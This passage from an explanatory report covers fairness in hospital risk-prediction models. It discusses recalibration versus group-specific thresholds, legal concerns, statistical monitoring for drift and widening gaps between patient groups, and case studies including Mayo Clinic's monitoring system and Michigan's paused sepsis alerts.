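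A hospital with few data scientists could copy this approach, which was one of the project's aims. HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), a conference session on what appears to be the same project, says the team wrote its own code in R, a statistical programming language, because existing free tools had sparse, outdated documentation. The team published the code and a guide for other health systems.

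### Better calibration does not reliably narrow error gaps

Recalibrating a model separately for each group changes how many of that group's patients cross a fixed threshold. If one group's scores rise, the model will catch more of that group's sick patients but also give more of its healthy patients a false alarm. Whether the gaps between groups in these two rates shrink depends on each group's rates before recalibration.

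Roy and colleagues tested recalibration and group thresholds on synthetic patients, in 48 runs that covered 16 simulated diseases. Full recalibration for each insurance group improved calibration in 33 of the 48 runs, but the equalised odds difference between groups narrowed in only 19 and widened in 28. The average change in that difference was close to zero. When the researchers then chose a threshold for each group, the difference narrowed in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points before any correction to 22.

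Those thresholds predictably did better because they were chosen to minimise that gap, although the researchers measured the result on patients not used to choose them. The effect sizes depend on how the team generated the patient data. A hospital has to measure missed cases separately, because improved calibration reveals little about them.

A comparison on real patients found the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates. US guidelines advise doctors to consider statins for people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%. Using records from 25,619 people, researchers recalibrated a risk model separately for Black women, Black men, non-Black women and non-Black men. This brought predicted and observed risk closer together at 7.5% in all four groups, but made sensitivity at that threshold differ more between them. When the researchers instead trained the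 model to equalise error rates, people given a risk of 20%, the guidelines' higher threshold, had a true risk of about 44%.

### One threshold or several?

People who want equal sensitivity focus on the patients the model misses. If flagged patients get a visit from a nurse, and the model misses 60% of readmissions in one group and 27% in another, the first group gets less of the help it needs. Mackin and colleagues' criteria follow this reasoning.

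Those who want one threshold for all groups argue that it should reflect the benefit and harm of acting on each patient's score. If the scores are calibrated, two patients with the same score have the same chance of benefiting, whatever their group. A miscalibrated tool can harm patients directly by sending home someone who needs care or admitting someone who doesn't, an example given in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava, 2025). Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can even leave every group worse off.

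The invented hospital with complete records is an example. Its scores were all correct, but sensitivity was 31% in group A and 57% in group B. To raise group A's sensitivity to 57%, the hospital would have to call about 340 of the 900 group A patients with no earlier admission. It would have to choose them by lottery, because all 900 have a score of 10%. It would make nine unnecessary calls to these patients for each useful one, although its 20% threshold means accepting at most four.

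The hospital could also close the gap by lowering group B's sensitivity to 31%. It would stop calling about 115 patients, each with a 40% risk of readmission. The two groups would then have equal sensitivity, but nobody in group A would be better off, and group B, the sicker group, would get less help. This is the most serious objection to equal error rates as a goal.

Worst-group training, described in the previous section, does not reward this outcome. A hospital can prevent it when setting thresholds by requiring that no group's sensitivity falls, but it will then need staff time to handle the extra flags.

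Recalibration can also create a gap in sensitivity while helping the group that the model served worst. When group B's earlier admissions were missing from the records, the model flagged 31% of readmitted patients in both groups. Separate recalibration would raise the scores of group B's 750 unflagged patients from 19% to 30%, their true average risk, and the hospital would flag all of them. Sensitivity would be 100% in group B and still 31% in group A, so the model would be far from meeting the equal-sensitivity criterion it met before. But if staff could make 750 more calls, group B would be better off, as the earlier net benefit calculation showed, and group A would lose nothing.

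A single threshold is harder to justify when the score doesn't measure need. The cost-based algorithm applied the same threshold to everyone, and Black patients had to be sicker to reach it. A lower threshold for Black patients would have helped, though a better label would address the cause.

Many thresholds are also set without weighing benefit and harm. Duke's health system set the threshold on a readmission model from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic records, to flag the 25% of patients at highest risk. According to *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring*, that was the share of discharged patients whom staff thought they could help. Staffing limits give no particular reason to use the same threshold for every group. But when staff can help only a limited number of patients, each extra place for one group comes from another, so the hospital still has to decide who would benefit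 most.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) found that the loss of accuracy in such cases was negligible in several public programmes with limited places. One was in Johnson County, Kansas, which wanted to offer mental health support to the 500 people most at risk of being jailed. These results suggest that a hospital should measure the loss before assuming that it is large. Even a small overall loss, however, may fall mostly on one group.

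The choice between a single threshold and group thresholds should depend on what happens to flagged patients. If they receive a drug with side effects, and trials have shown the level of risk at which its benefit outweighs its harm, calibrated scores and a single threshold are easier to defend. If they receive a phone call that does little harm, the case is stronger for lowering the threshold in a group whose patients the model often misses, as long as other patients still get their calls.

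### Can a hospital legally treat groups differently?

A group threshold works only if the software knows each patient's group when it makes the prediction. Roy and colleagues say group thresholds therefore need explicit legal, ethical and clinical oversight. If a hospital flags Black patients at a risk score of 15% and White patients at 20%, two patients with the same score can get different treatment because of their race. If it uses 20% for both, it may miss more patients in one group. US discrimination law calls the first problem disparate treatment and the second disparate impact, and a hospital that fixes one may create the other.

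Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. Insurance is not on that list, so the New York readmission model's insurance-based thresholds may be easier to defend than the asthma model's race-based ones.

Supporters of group thresholds can reply that the thresholds are meant to correct a known error, which ignoring race would leave in place. Recalibration by race doesn't avoid the legal question, because two patients with otherwise identical records would get different scores. It also puts race back into the prediction when many hospitals are removing it from their formulas. If a hospital knows the cause of the error, such as admissions to other hospitals that are missing from its records, it can reduce the problem by adjusting for that cause.

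### When group thresholds make gaps wider

Most evidence on group thresholds comes from studies of a single data set. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, lending, education, health and other fields. Two of the eight used the same data. Each evaluation included up to three types of model, giving 21 tests in total. The results below are for the tool when it was set to equalise flagging rates.

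| Gap in flagging rates before correction | Tests | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Under 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The tool was more likely to help when the original gap was large. When there was almost no gap, the tool usually widened it slightly. In a model of farm loans, for example, the gap between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The pattern is suggestive at best, because that row has only four tests, from two lending data sets.

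Four of the five failures in the top row came from very small groups. One criminal justice test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so changing the decision for one person could determine the size of the gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 tests. Excluding these groups makes the measurement more reliable, but it doesn't show that the tool helped the people in them, who in a hospital may be the patients at greatest risk of being overlooked.

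The remaining failure arose because the tool chose its thresholds using the records used to train the model. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores for them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. In the only health data set, a US survey of 15,830 people used to predict health care use, the same problem widened the random forest's gap between racial groups from 8.9 to 25.3 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on records kept out of training, the gap narrowed from 8.6 to 3.7 points.

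A correction can also narrow the gap between groups while greatly changing the predictions for everyone. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction, the ratio was almost exactly 1, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall. The true rate was 20%. Part of this change came from the tool's different rule for choosing thresholds, and Narla did not separate the effect of that rule from the effect of the fairness constraint. In a hospital, the same correction would produce ten times as many alerts, and an audit that reported only the ratio between groups would count it as a success.

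## How is a model in use monitored for new gaps between groups?

A gap between groups can open after a hospital has audited and corrected a model, because patients, records and care keep changing. To find new gaps, the hospital has to keep measuring the model's inputs, scores and errors separately for each group. Some of these figures are available the same day, but the hospital can't tell whether the model is missing patients it should flag until their outcomes are known, weeks or months later.

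### Types of drift

Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, such as an older population or a new blood test. Target drift is a change in how common the outcome is, and concept drift is a change in the risk associated with the same inputs. All three resemble the differences between groups described earlier, but they arise over time.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. In one example, a software update to mammography equipment subtly changed the images, and the share of women called back for more tests tripled, although the AI system reading the images had not changed. Several types of drift can occur together. For example, vaccination against COVID-19 made the disease less common (target drift) and changed how often it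 led to death (concept drift). Working out how much each contributes to a fall in performance is still an unsolved problem.

Drift is called fairness drift when it changes a gap between groups. Suppose group B makes up a fifth of a hospital's patients, and a clinic that mostly serves group B starts sending blood results under a code the model doesn't recognise. The share of group B patients with a missing result rises from 10% to 40%, but the share across the whole hospital rises only from 10% to 16%. Even a change that affects everyone's scores equally can open a gap, because one group may have more patients just above the decision threshold.

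### What a hospital can see at once

| What to compare between groups | When it is available | What a change may reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including missing values | Same day | A broken data feed, a new code, different patients | Whether predictions are worse |
| Risk scores and share of patients flagged | Same day | The model flags one group more or less often than before | Whether the group's health or the model's accuracy changed |
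| What staff do after a flag | Within days | Staff respond to fewer flags for one group | Whether the flags were right |
| Sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and calibration | Once outcomes are known, so at least 30 days for readmission | More missed patients, more false alarms or wrong risks | Why performance changed |

Daily counts of a model's alerts can give an early warning of a large change. For example, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system that tracks inputs, outputs and how staff use them, without needing outcome data.

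Some drift does not change these early figures. Suppose a home nursing service that mainly helped group B closes. Patients' records at discharge look the same as before, so the model gives them the same scores, but more of them return to hospital. The hospital can detect that the scores are now too low only by comparing them with outcomes.

Once patients' outcomes are known, checking AUC alone is not enough to monitor a model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which seven kidney injury models ranked patients about as well after nine years as at the start, but their calibration had worsened. Outcomes can also mislead, because the model's alerts may prompt care that changes them.

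### Control charts and cumulative sums

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) treats monitoring clinical AI as a form of hospital quality improvement, a field that has long used control charts. To make one, a hospital calculates the average and standard deviation of a measure during a stable period. It draws limits three standard deviations above and below the average, plots each month's result and investigates any point outside the limits. If nothing has changed, about one point in 370 falls outside by chance.

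Control charts are good at detecting sudden, large changes but slow to detect moderate ones in small groups. If group B has 40 readmissions a month and the model's sensitivity is 70%, the chart's limits are about 48% and 92%. If the true sensitivity falls to 55%, the measured sensitivity will fall below the lower limit in only about one month in five.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

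S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + gap − k)

Here S(t) is the running total in month t, starting from zero, and k is an allowance for gaps too small to matter. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds h. With k = 0.02 and h = 0.10, a steady gap of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, has this effect:

| Month | Gap | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
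| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 (alarm) |

A steady gap of 0.15 would trigger the alarm in the first month, and a steady gap of 0.03 would trigger it in the eleventh. A gap of 0.02 or less would never trigger it.

These settings suit only large groups. If two groups each have 40 readmissions a month and the model's true sensitivity is 70% in both, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The chance of a false alarm in the first month alone is then about one in eight.

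The hospital also has to decide what to do about a gap that existed when monitoring began. Roy and colleagues subtract the average gap during a baseline period, so their monitor detects only increases in the gap. If a model goes live with a 15-point gap that never changes, the monitor won't flag it.

A fixed limit avoids this problem. Narla used a conventional limit of 0.1 to monitor the 21 corrected models described earlier, most of which were not medical. Nine of them triggered an alarm within two steps of going live, because the correction had never brought their gap below the limit. Narla then simulated deterioration. In one model, the gap grew from 0.01 to a peak of about 0.13 without an alarm, because the running total had not built up enough to trigger one before monitoring ended. Narla chose the size of each deterioration, so the results can be used to assess the monitor but not to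 estimate how often models fail in practice.

### Calibration curves and adaptive windows

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used two methods that work through patients one at a time instead of month by month. The first, a dynamic calibration curve, uses the recalibration equation from the previous section, with intercept a and slope b, to estimate the observed risk at each score. If the model is well calibrated at the start, a is 0 and b is 1. After each patient's outcome is known, a program moves a and b slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction for that patient. In the simplest version, a changes by

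step size × (outcome − predicted risk),

where the outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Take patients with a predicted risk of 10% and a step size of 0.01. Each one who is readmitted raises a by 0.009, and each one who isn't lowers it by 0.001. If 10% are readmitted, these changes cancel out on average. If 15% are readmitted, a drifts upwards and the curve rises with it. The distance between a patient's risk score and the curve is an estimate of the model's current calibration error.

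The second method, adaptive windowing (Adwin), checks these errors for an increase. It keeps a list of recent errors, splits the list into an older and a newer part at many points, and compares the average error in each part. If the newer average is higher by more than chance would explain, it raises an alert and drops the older part. The list therefore grows while performance is stable and shrinks after a change. The patients whose errors remain on the list reflect current conditions, so the hospital can use their data to recalibrate the model.

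### Two-sample tests

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests with known error rates. They propose comparing a sample of patients from before deployment with one from after.

Hospitals first test whether the data have changed. For a single input, such as age, they can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of patients at or below each age in an earlier and a recent sample and takes the largest difference. Other tests, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare many inputs at once but may need far more patients to detect a change.

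If the data have changed, the next test is whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital is willing to accept. Let M₀ be the earlier performance, M₁ the current performance and τ the largest acceptable drop. The hypotheses are

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ.

The tolerance τ prevents alarms about real but trivial differences, which any test will detect if the samples are large enough. It also makes harm to small groups harder to prove. Suppose τ is 5 points and the hospital measures group B's sensitivity in 40 readmitted patients before and 40 after. The measured drop would have to be about 22 points for the hospital to conclude, at the 5% level, that the true drop exceeds 5 points.

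Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups, then collecting more outcomes from those groups to recalibrate the model. A hospital should run this test even if overall performance has not fallen. Suppose group B accounts for 40 of 100 readmissions. If sensitivity falls by 10 points in B but stays the same in A, overall sensitivity falls by only 4 points, which an overall test with a 5-point tolerance would not flag.

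### Eleven years of operations on US veterans

Davis and colleagues studied fairness drift in 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities from 2013 to 2023. They used the 2013 data to build three models, which predict death (AUC 0.88), unplanned readmission (AUC 0.76) and pneumonia (AUC 0.85) within 30 days of surgery. The models' inputs resemble those of an established American surgical risk calculator and do not include race.

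The researchers then applied two versions of each model to the records of operations from 2014 onwards. They left one version unchanged and monitored the other across all patients together, using the dynamic calibration curve and Adwin. After each alert, they used a statistical procedure to decide whether to keep the model as it was or recalibrate it, and by which method. They never retrained the models. Every quarter, they measured performance for Black and White patients and for women and men.

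| Model | Times recalibrated | Accuracy gap between Black and White patients | Accuracy gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | No widening reported | Widened; updating reduced the widening |
| Readmission | 6 | Stable with or without updating | Widened; updating returned it to near its original size |
| Pneumonia | 4 | Widened; updating did not close it | Widened; updating had no clear effect |

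The gaps in specificity that widened followed the same pattern. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients, for whom it had started about 1 point higher. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but left the new gap in place. The paper is inconsistent about the accuracy gap between women and men in this model. According to its results section, updating had no effect on the gap, but according to its discussion, updating reduced some of the widening.

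The original pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Recalibrating the model on all patients, 91% of whom were men, improved calibration more for men than for women, so in later years the updated model had a larger gap than the original. A monitoring system that showed only the gap, and not each group's results, would have made the original model look fairer even though its calibration was worse.

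As in the birth weight study, accuracy is a poor guide to how many patients a model misses. In 2013, the readmission model was about 10 points more accurate for women, who were readmitted less often than men, but its sensitivity was 14 points lower for them. When accuracy gaps between the sexes widened, they widened in favor of women, for whom accuracy was already higher.

Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy and calibration but lowered its sensitivity below the 2013 level. This is probably because readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. Recalibration would then have lowered the scores, so fewer patients reached the decision threshold of 8.8%. If flagged patients get extra help, a smaller share of those later readmitted would have received it than in 2013, and checking only accuracy and calibration would not reveal this.

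Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many measures for steady trends at a stricter significance level of 1% but did not otherwise correct for the number of tests, so the evidence that gaps change over time is stronger than the evidence about any one gap.

Even this cohort was too small to compare any racial groups other than Black and White patients. From 2014 onwards, it included 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients, or about 290 a quarter. If 1% of these patients died, as in the whole cohort, that would be about three deaths a quarter.

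### False alarms and repeated testing

A hospital that tests 12 groups on three measures every month runs 36 tests each time. At the usual 5% significance level, about two will raise a false alarm even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%.

The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so each test uses 0.14% instead of 5%. This brings the monthly chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but makes real gaps harder to detect. If the standard error of a gap is 10 points, the measured gap must reach about 32 points to raise an alarm, up from about 20.

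A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. A hospital might accept one false alarm in ten if the other nine reveal real problems. Dolin and colleagues recommend versions of this method designed for continuous monitoring, such as SAFFRON, because the hospital doesn't know in advance how many tests it will run.

The usual measure of false alarms for a CUSUM is the average run length, which is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed. If each monitor has an average run length of 50 months, a hospital with ten of them would get a false alarm about every five months. Raising the alarm threshold, h, makes false alarms less frequent but also delays real ones.

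Roy and colleagues measured this trade-off in 48 runs, covering 16 diseases in each of their three separately generated cohorts of synthetic patients. The monitor tracked the equalised odds difference between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. At window 20, the researchers introduced a fault that made the model miss more and more patients in the Medicaid and uninsured group. They set h as a multiple of the gap's standard deviation during the baseline period, with a minimum of 0.15.

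| Alarm level (h), in standard deviations | Faults detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

Moving from the lowest to the highest alarm level cut false alarms by about four-fifths but nearly doubled the average detection delay, from about 1,800 patients to 3,400. These averages leave out faults that the monitor never detected, so they understate how much a high alarm level impairs detection.

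The errors depended much more on the cohort than on the disease. At the middle alarm level, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed faults came from another. The cohort with the missed faults had the noisiest baseline, so the formula gave it the highest alarm level, which made its faults even harder to detect. An alarm level that worked well in one cohort could therefore fail in another, which is a good reason not to copy another hospital's settings, although three cohorts are too few to show how common this is. Roy and colleagues advise each hospital to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, set the alarm level using its own data, and repeat this when its patients change.

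The alarm should go off sooner when a delay would do more harm. If a sepsis model misses cases for a few weeks, patients could die, so a hospital may prefer a low alarm threshold and accept more investigations. Waiting for firmer evidence may be reasonable for a model that prompts phone calls after discharge. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for a warning and for action. A hospital could then check the data at a low threshold and change the model at a higher one.

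### A working system at Mayo Clinic

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe how Mayo Clinic in Minnesota monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care, which relieves symptoms and distress in people with serious illness. The model uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day.

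The monitoring system compares the past two weeks' inputs and risk scores with the training data. It also tracks missing values and the number of predictions each day. Inputs are ranked by their importance to the model, so staff know which changes to investigate first.

The system took six months to build. Four members of the data science team take turns running it for a month at a time, and the person on duty checks it every Monday and Thursday. A check takes 5 to 10 minutes if nothing is wrong, or between 9 and 17 hours a year. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need between a quarter and a half of one full-time post for routine checks. Investigating and repairing faults takes extra time. When the pandemic led to furloughs of IT staff, technical problems that usually took a day to fix took up to a week.

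Most of the faults that Faust and colleagues list were technical, such as an unavailable database or an expired security certificate. But the system also detected drift when troponin, a blood test for heart damage, seemed to become less common. The laboratory had adopted a new code for the test that was not in the training data, and the team fixed this by linking the code to the model's troponin input.

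It can be harder to judge whether a slower change matters. Over two years, the model's average risk score rose by 0.005% a day. The rise was statistically significant, but Faust and colleagues consider it small in practice. If the figure is in percentage points, the total rise is about 3.7 points, which is substantial for a model that gives most patients a score near zero.

The system does not collect outcomes, so it cannot calculate sensitivity or calibration. The team had planned to record which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority. Even those records could hide unequal access, because they would show who received palliative care, not who needed it. The system can detect a broken data feed, but none of its five screens compares groups of patients, and it was not built to find new gaps between them.

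Monitoring each patient group separately would be easy to program but would create more work for staff. The system already marks an input in red if its change is significant at the 5% level, so about six of the 126 inputs could turn red by chance. Testing every input in ten patient groups would produce about 63 false signals. A hospital could reduce that number by tracking only a few important inputs, the share of patients flagged and one measure of missed patients for each group.

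Other hospitals have built systems that cover many models. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, designed with clinicians, leaders and technical staff. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* reports that the platform focuses on fairness and equity as well as accuracy. At Stanford Health Care, each model's monitoring plan states what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must act and what that person should do. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues developed this approach, and their paper *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025) lists effort and cost among the obstacles for health systems with fewer resources. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes that some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist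 jointly responsible for each model, so even a model with no faults requires time from three people.

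## When should a model be updated, restricted or withdrawn?

When monitoring shows that a model works worse for one group than it used to, the hospital has to decide what to change and whether to keep using the model in the meantime. These decisions depend on what went wrong, how soon patients could be harmed, and how those patients would fare without the model.

### Matching the response to the fault

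The table lists the possible responses from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Finding that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Investigate | A result passes the warning level, or staff report a problem, and nobody knows the cause |
| Change the threshold | Risk scores still match observed risk in every group, but staff can no longer handle the number of flags, or the benefit of acting on a flag has changed |
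| Recalibrate | The model still ranks patients well, but its scores are too high or too low, and the recorded outcomes are trustworthy |
| Retrain | The model ranks patients worse than before, because treatments, records or patients have changed |
| Stop use for one group | The fault affects only that group, and its patients would be better off without the model |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The fault began with an update, and the earlier version works better on current patients |
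| Withdraw | The model does more harm than good, and no repair will be ready soon enough |

Sometimes a problem can be fixed without changing the model. If a laboratory starts using a new code for a blood test, as happened at Mayo Clinic, the hospital can link the code to the right input. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking first whether performance has really fallen, then whether the patients or the measurements have changed, and finally whether staff now define or record the outcome differently.

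In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) match common causes of dataset shift to remedies. If a disease becomes more or less common, they advise recalibrating the model, and retraining it if necessary. If a new treatment changes patients' risk, they advise retraining on data collected since the treatment was adopted. A sudden event such as a new disease may justify turning the model off temporarily.

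When several repairs would work, the smallest is usually the safest, because a larger one takes more data to fit. In the study of US veterans, Davis and colleagues used an updating procedure that could leave the model unchanged, shift all its scores, or adjust them with a straight line or a curve, and it favoured the smaller changes. Even small updates sometimes widened gaps between groups, so the hospital has to repeat the subgroup evaluation after every update.

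Retraining can also cause what Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, call feedback loop failure. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating, the model flags them, and the nurses' response halves that risk. The records will show 20 deteriorations instead of 40. A model retrained on these records will give similar patients a score of 20%. If the decision threshold is 30%, the model will stop flagging them, and their risk will go back to 40%. If two groups are equally ill but nurses respond faster to flags for group A than for group B, retraining will lower group A's scores more.

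How fast to act depends on the speed and size of the change. If a model used for diagnosis or triage changes suddenly and substantially, Rotalinti and colleagues suggest suspending the model, investigating urgently or notifying the authorities. For a slow, small change in a screening model, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. They add that a change with little effect on safety may still be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group.

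### The sepsis model that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped alerts from Epic's sepsis model, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in Michigan's and three other health systems. The combined daily figures are shown below, by week.

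| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Cancelled operations kept healthier patients away, which explains part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert but can't explain the rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts, a share of 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both.

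The two papers on this case give different accounts of the problem. Finlayson and colleagues write that the alerts were spurious because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, but point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the Michigan committee that made the decision, co-wrote both papers. The evidence supports the pause as a response to workload, but it does not show how many alerts were false or whether staff missed any cases of sepsis afterwards. Wong and colleagues call the decision a pause, while Finlayson and colleagues say the committee decommissioned the model, and neither paper reports whether the alerts resumed.

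Raising the alert threshold would have been a milder response. Michigan used a threshold of 6 on the model's own scale, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but if fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis, the remaining alerts could still have flagged the wrong patients.

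The choice of measure also affects how soon an investigation starts. If the hospitals had agreed to investigate any rise of 25% above the first row of the weekly figures, the share of patients with an alert would have passed that level two weeks after the first case, and the number of alerts would have passed it after three.

Michigan did not act on grounds of equity, and neither paper gives results by patient group. Hospitals have dropped other tools over equity concerns, including the kidney equation that adjusted for race. But the race adjustment was visible in the formula, and hospitals had a new equation to switch to. A machine learning model that starts to fail one group gives no such visible sign, so the hospital needs a rule for when to act on the model's results for each group.

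### Writing the rule in advance

Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, advise laboratories to set thresholds for escalation and human oversight in advance, and the same advice suits hospital wards. A committee that sets its limits after seeing a bad result can easily find reasons to keep a model that staff are used to. Rotalinti and colleagues give no numbers for their warning and action levels, because the acceptable risk depends on how staff use the model.

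Here is an invented rule for a model that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate (have a cardiac arrest, need intensive care unexpectedly or die) within 24 hours. When the model flags a patient, a specialist nurse comes to the bedside.

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Groups | Race, sex, age over 75, preferred language and insurance, plus any combination named before launch |
| Measure | The group's sensitivity compared with that of all other patients, every quarter |
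| Minimum data | 50 events in the group. If there are fewer, add earlier quarters, up to a year. If there are still too few, clinicians review every missed event |
| Warning level | The group's sensitivity is at least 10 points lower |
| Stop level | The group's sensitivity is at least 15 points lower, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap excludes zero |
| Who decides | The senior doctor on duty can restrict the model alone. Only the full committee can lift the restriction |
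| Deadline | Two weeks to look for a cause after a warning, 24 hours to act at the stop level |
| Other triggers | A 25% change in the share of any group flagged in a week, or a report from staff |

In the first quarter below, the model's true sensitivity has fallen to 55% in group B. In the second, it is 75% in both groups, and the measured gap is due to chance.

| | Other patients | Group B | Gap (95% confidence interval) | Result |
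|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with a real gap | 300 of 400 events flagged (75%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 20 points (8 to 32) | Stop level |
| Quarter with noise | 300 of 400 (75%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 10 points (−1 to 21) | Warning |

After the warning, the team checks the data feed and reads the records of the 28 patients the model missed. If it finds no fault, it leaves the model alone and combines this quarter's results with the next quarter's.

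With these numbers of events, chance alone would cause a warning for group B in about 3% of quarters and reach the stop level in about 0.25%. A real gap of 20 points would nearly always cause a warning, but it would fall short of the stop level in about 20% of quarters. A gap that grew by one point a quarter could take more than two years to reach the warning level, so the committee should also look at the trend.

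At the stop level, the alerts for group B should stay on during the repair, because the model still finds 55% of the patients in that group who deteriorate, and nurses might find fewer without the alerts. But because the model misses too many of these patients, nurses would have to stop treating the absence of a flag as a sign that a patient is safe, and go back to checking every patient on the affected wards at set times. Turning the alerts off would make more sense if the problem were instead too many false alarms for group B.

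Fosset and colleagues give an invented example in which a sepsis model's calibration gets worse for patients aged 70 and over, three months after the model goes live. The system automatically disables alerts for these patients, who return to standard care. The team finds that a change in working routines has altered the timing of the model's inputs. Engineers recalibrate the model, check its fairness, run it silently for seven days and then put it back into use.

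If the scores had become too low, the automatic pause would have removed correct alerts from patients who were already getting too few. Recalibration doesn't fix the cause, so correcting the timing would be better if the engineers could do it. Seven days is also too short to reveal a gap in sensitivity, because group B in the example above has only about six events a week.

For decisions like these, Fosset and colleagues recommend a team with five roles: a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a specialist in regulation, and a patient or community representative. The representative helps to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Finlayson and colleagues add that staff need an easy way to report concerns and should hear the outcome. At Michigan, the nurses' reports led to the pause.

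### Is the earlier version, or no model, any fairer?

Before withdrawing a model or going back to an earlier version, a hospital has to compare the current model, the earlier version and care without a model for each patient group, using an outcome that matters to patients. The alternatives are not necessarily safer, because patients and records may have changed since the earlier version worked well, and doctors and nurses working without a model can also miss more patients in one group than in another.

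For the deterioration model, that result could be the share of deteriorating patients whom a senior clinician sees in time. Here are invented figures.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| Earlier version | 74% | 60% | 14 points |
| No model | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

Withdrawing the model would narrow the gap between the groups by 5 percentage points but leave both worse off. Returning to the earlier version would help group B and harm group A. If 400 patients in group A and 100 in group B deteriorate each year, 5 more patients in group B and 24 fewer in group A would be seen in time. The earlier version would be preferable if the rule is that at least 60% of deteriorating patients in every group must be seen in time, and the current one if the aim is to maximise the total number seen in time. The committee should choose between these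 rules before it sees the figures.

The figures for the earlier version are the easiest to estimate. If the hospital has kept the old software and a record of its settings, it can run that version on data from recent patients and count those it would have flagged. The hospital still has to assume that staff would respond to those flags as they do now.

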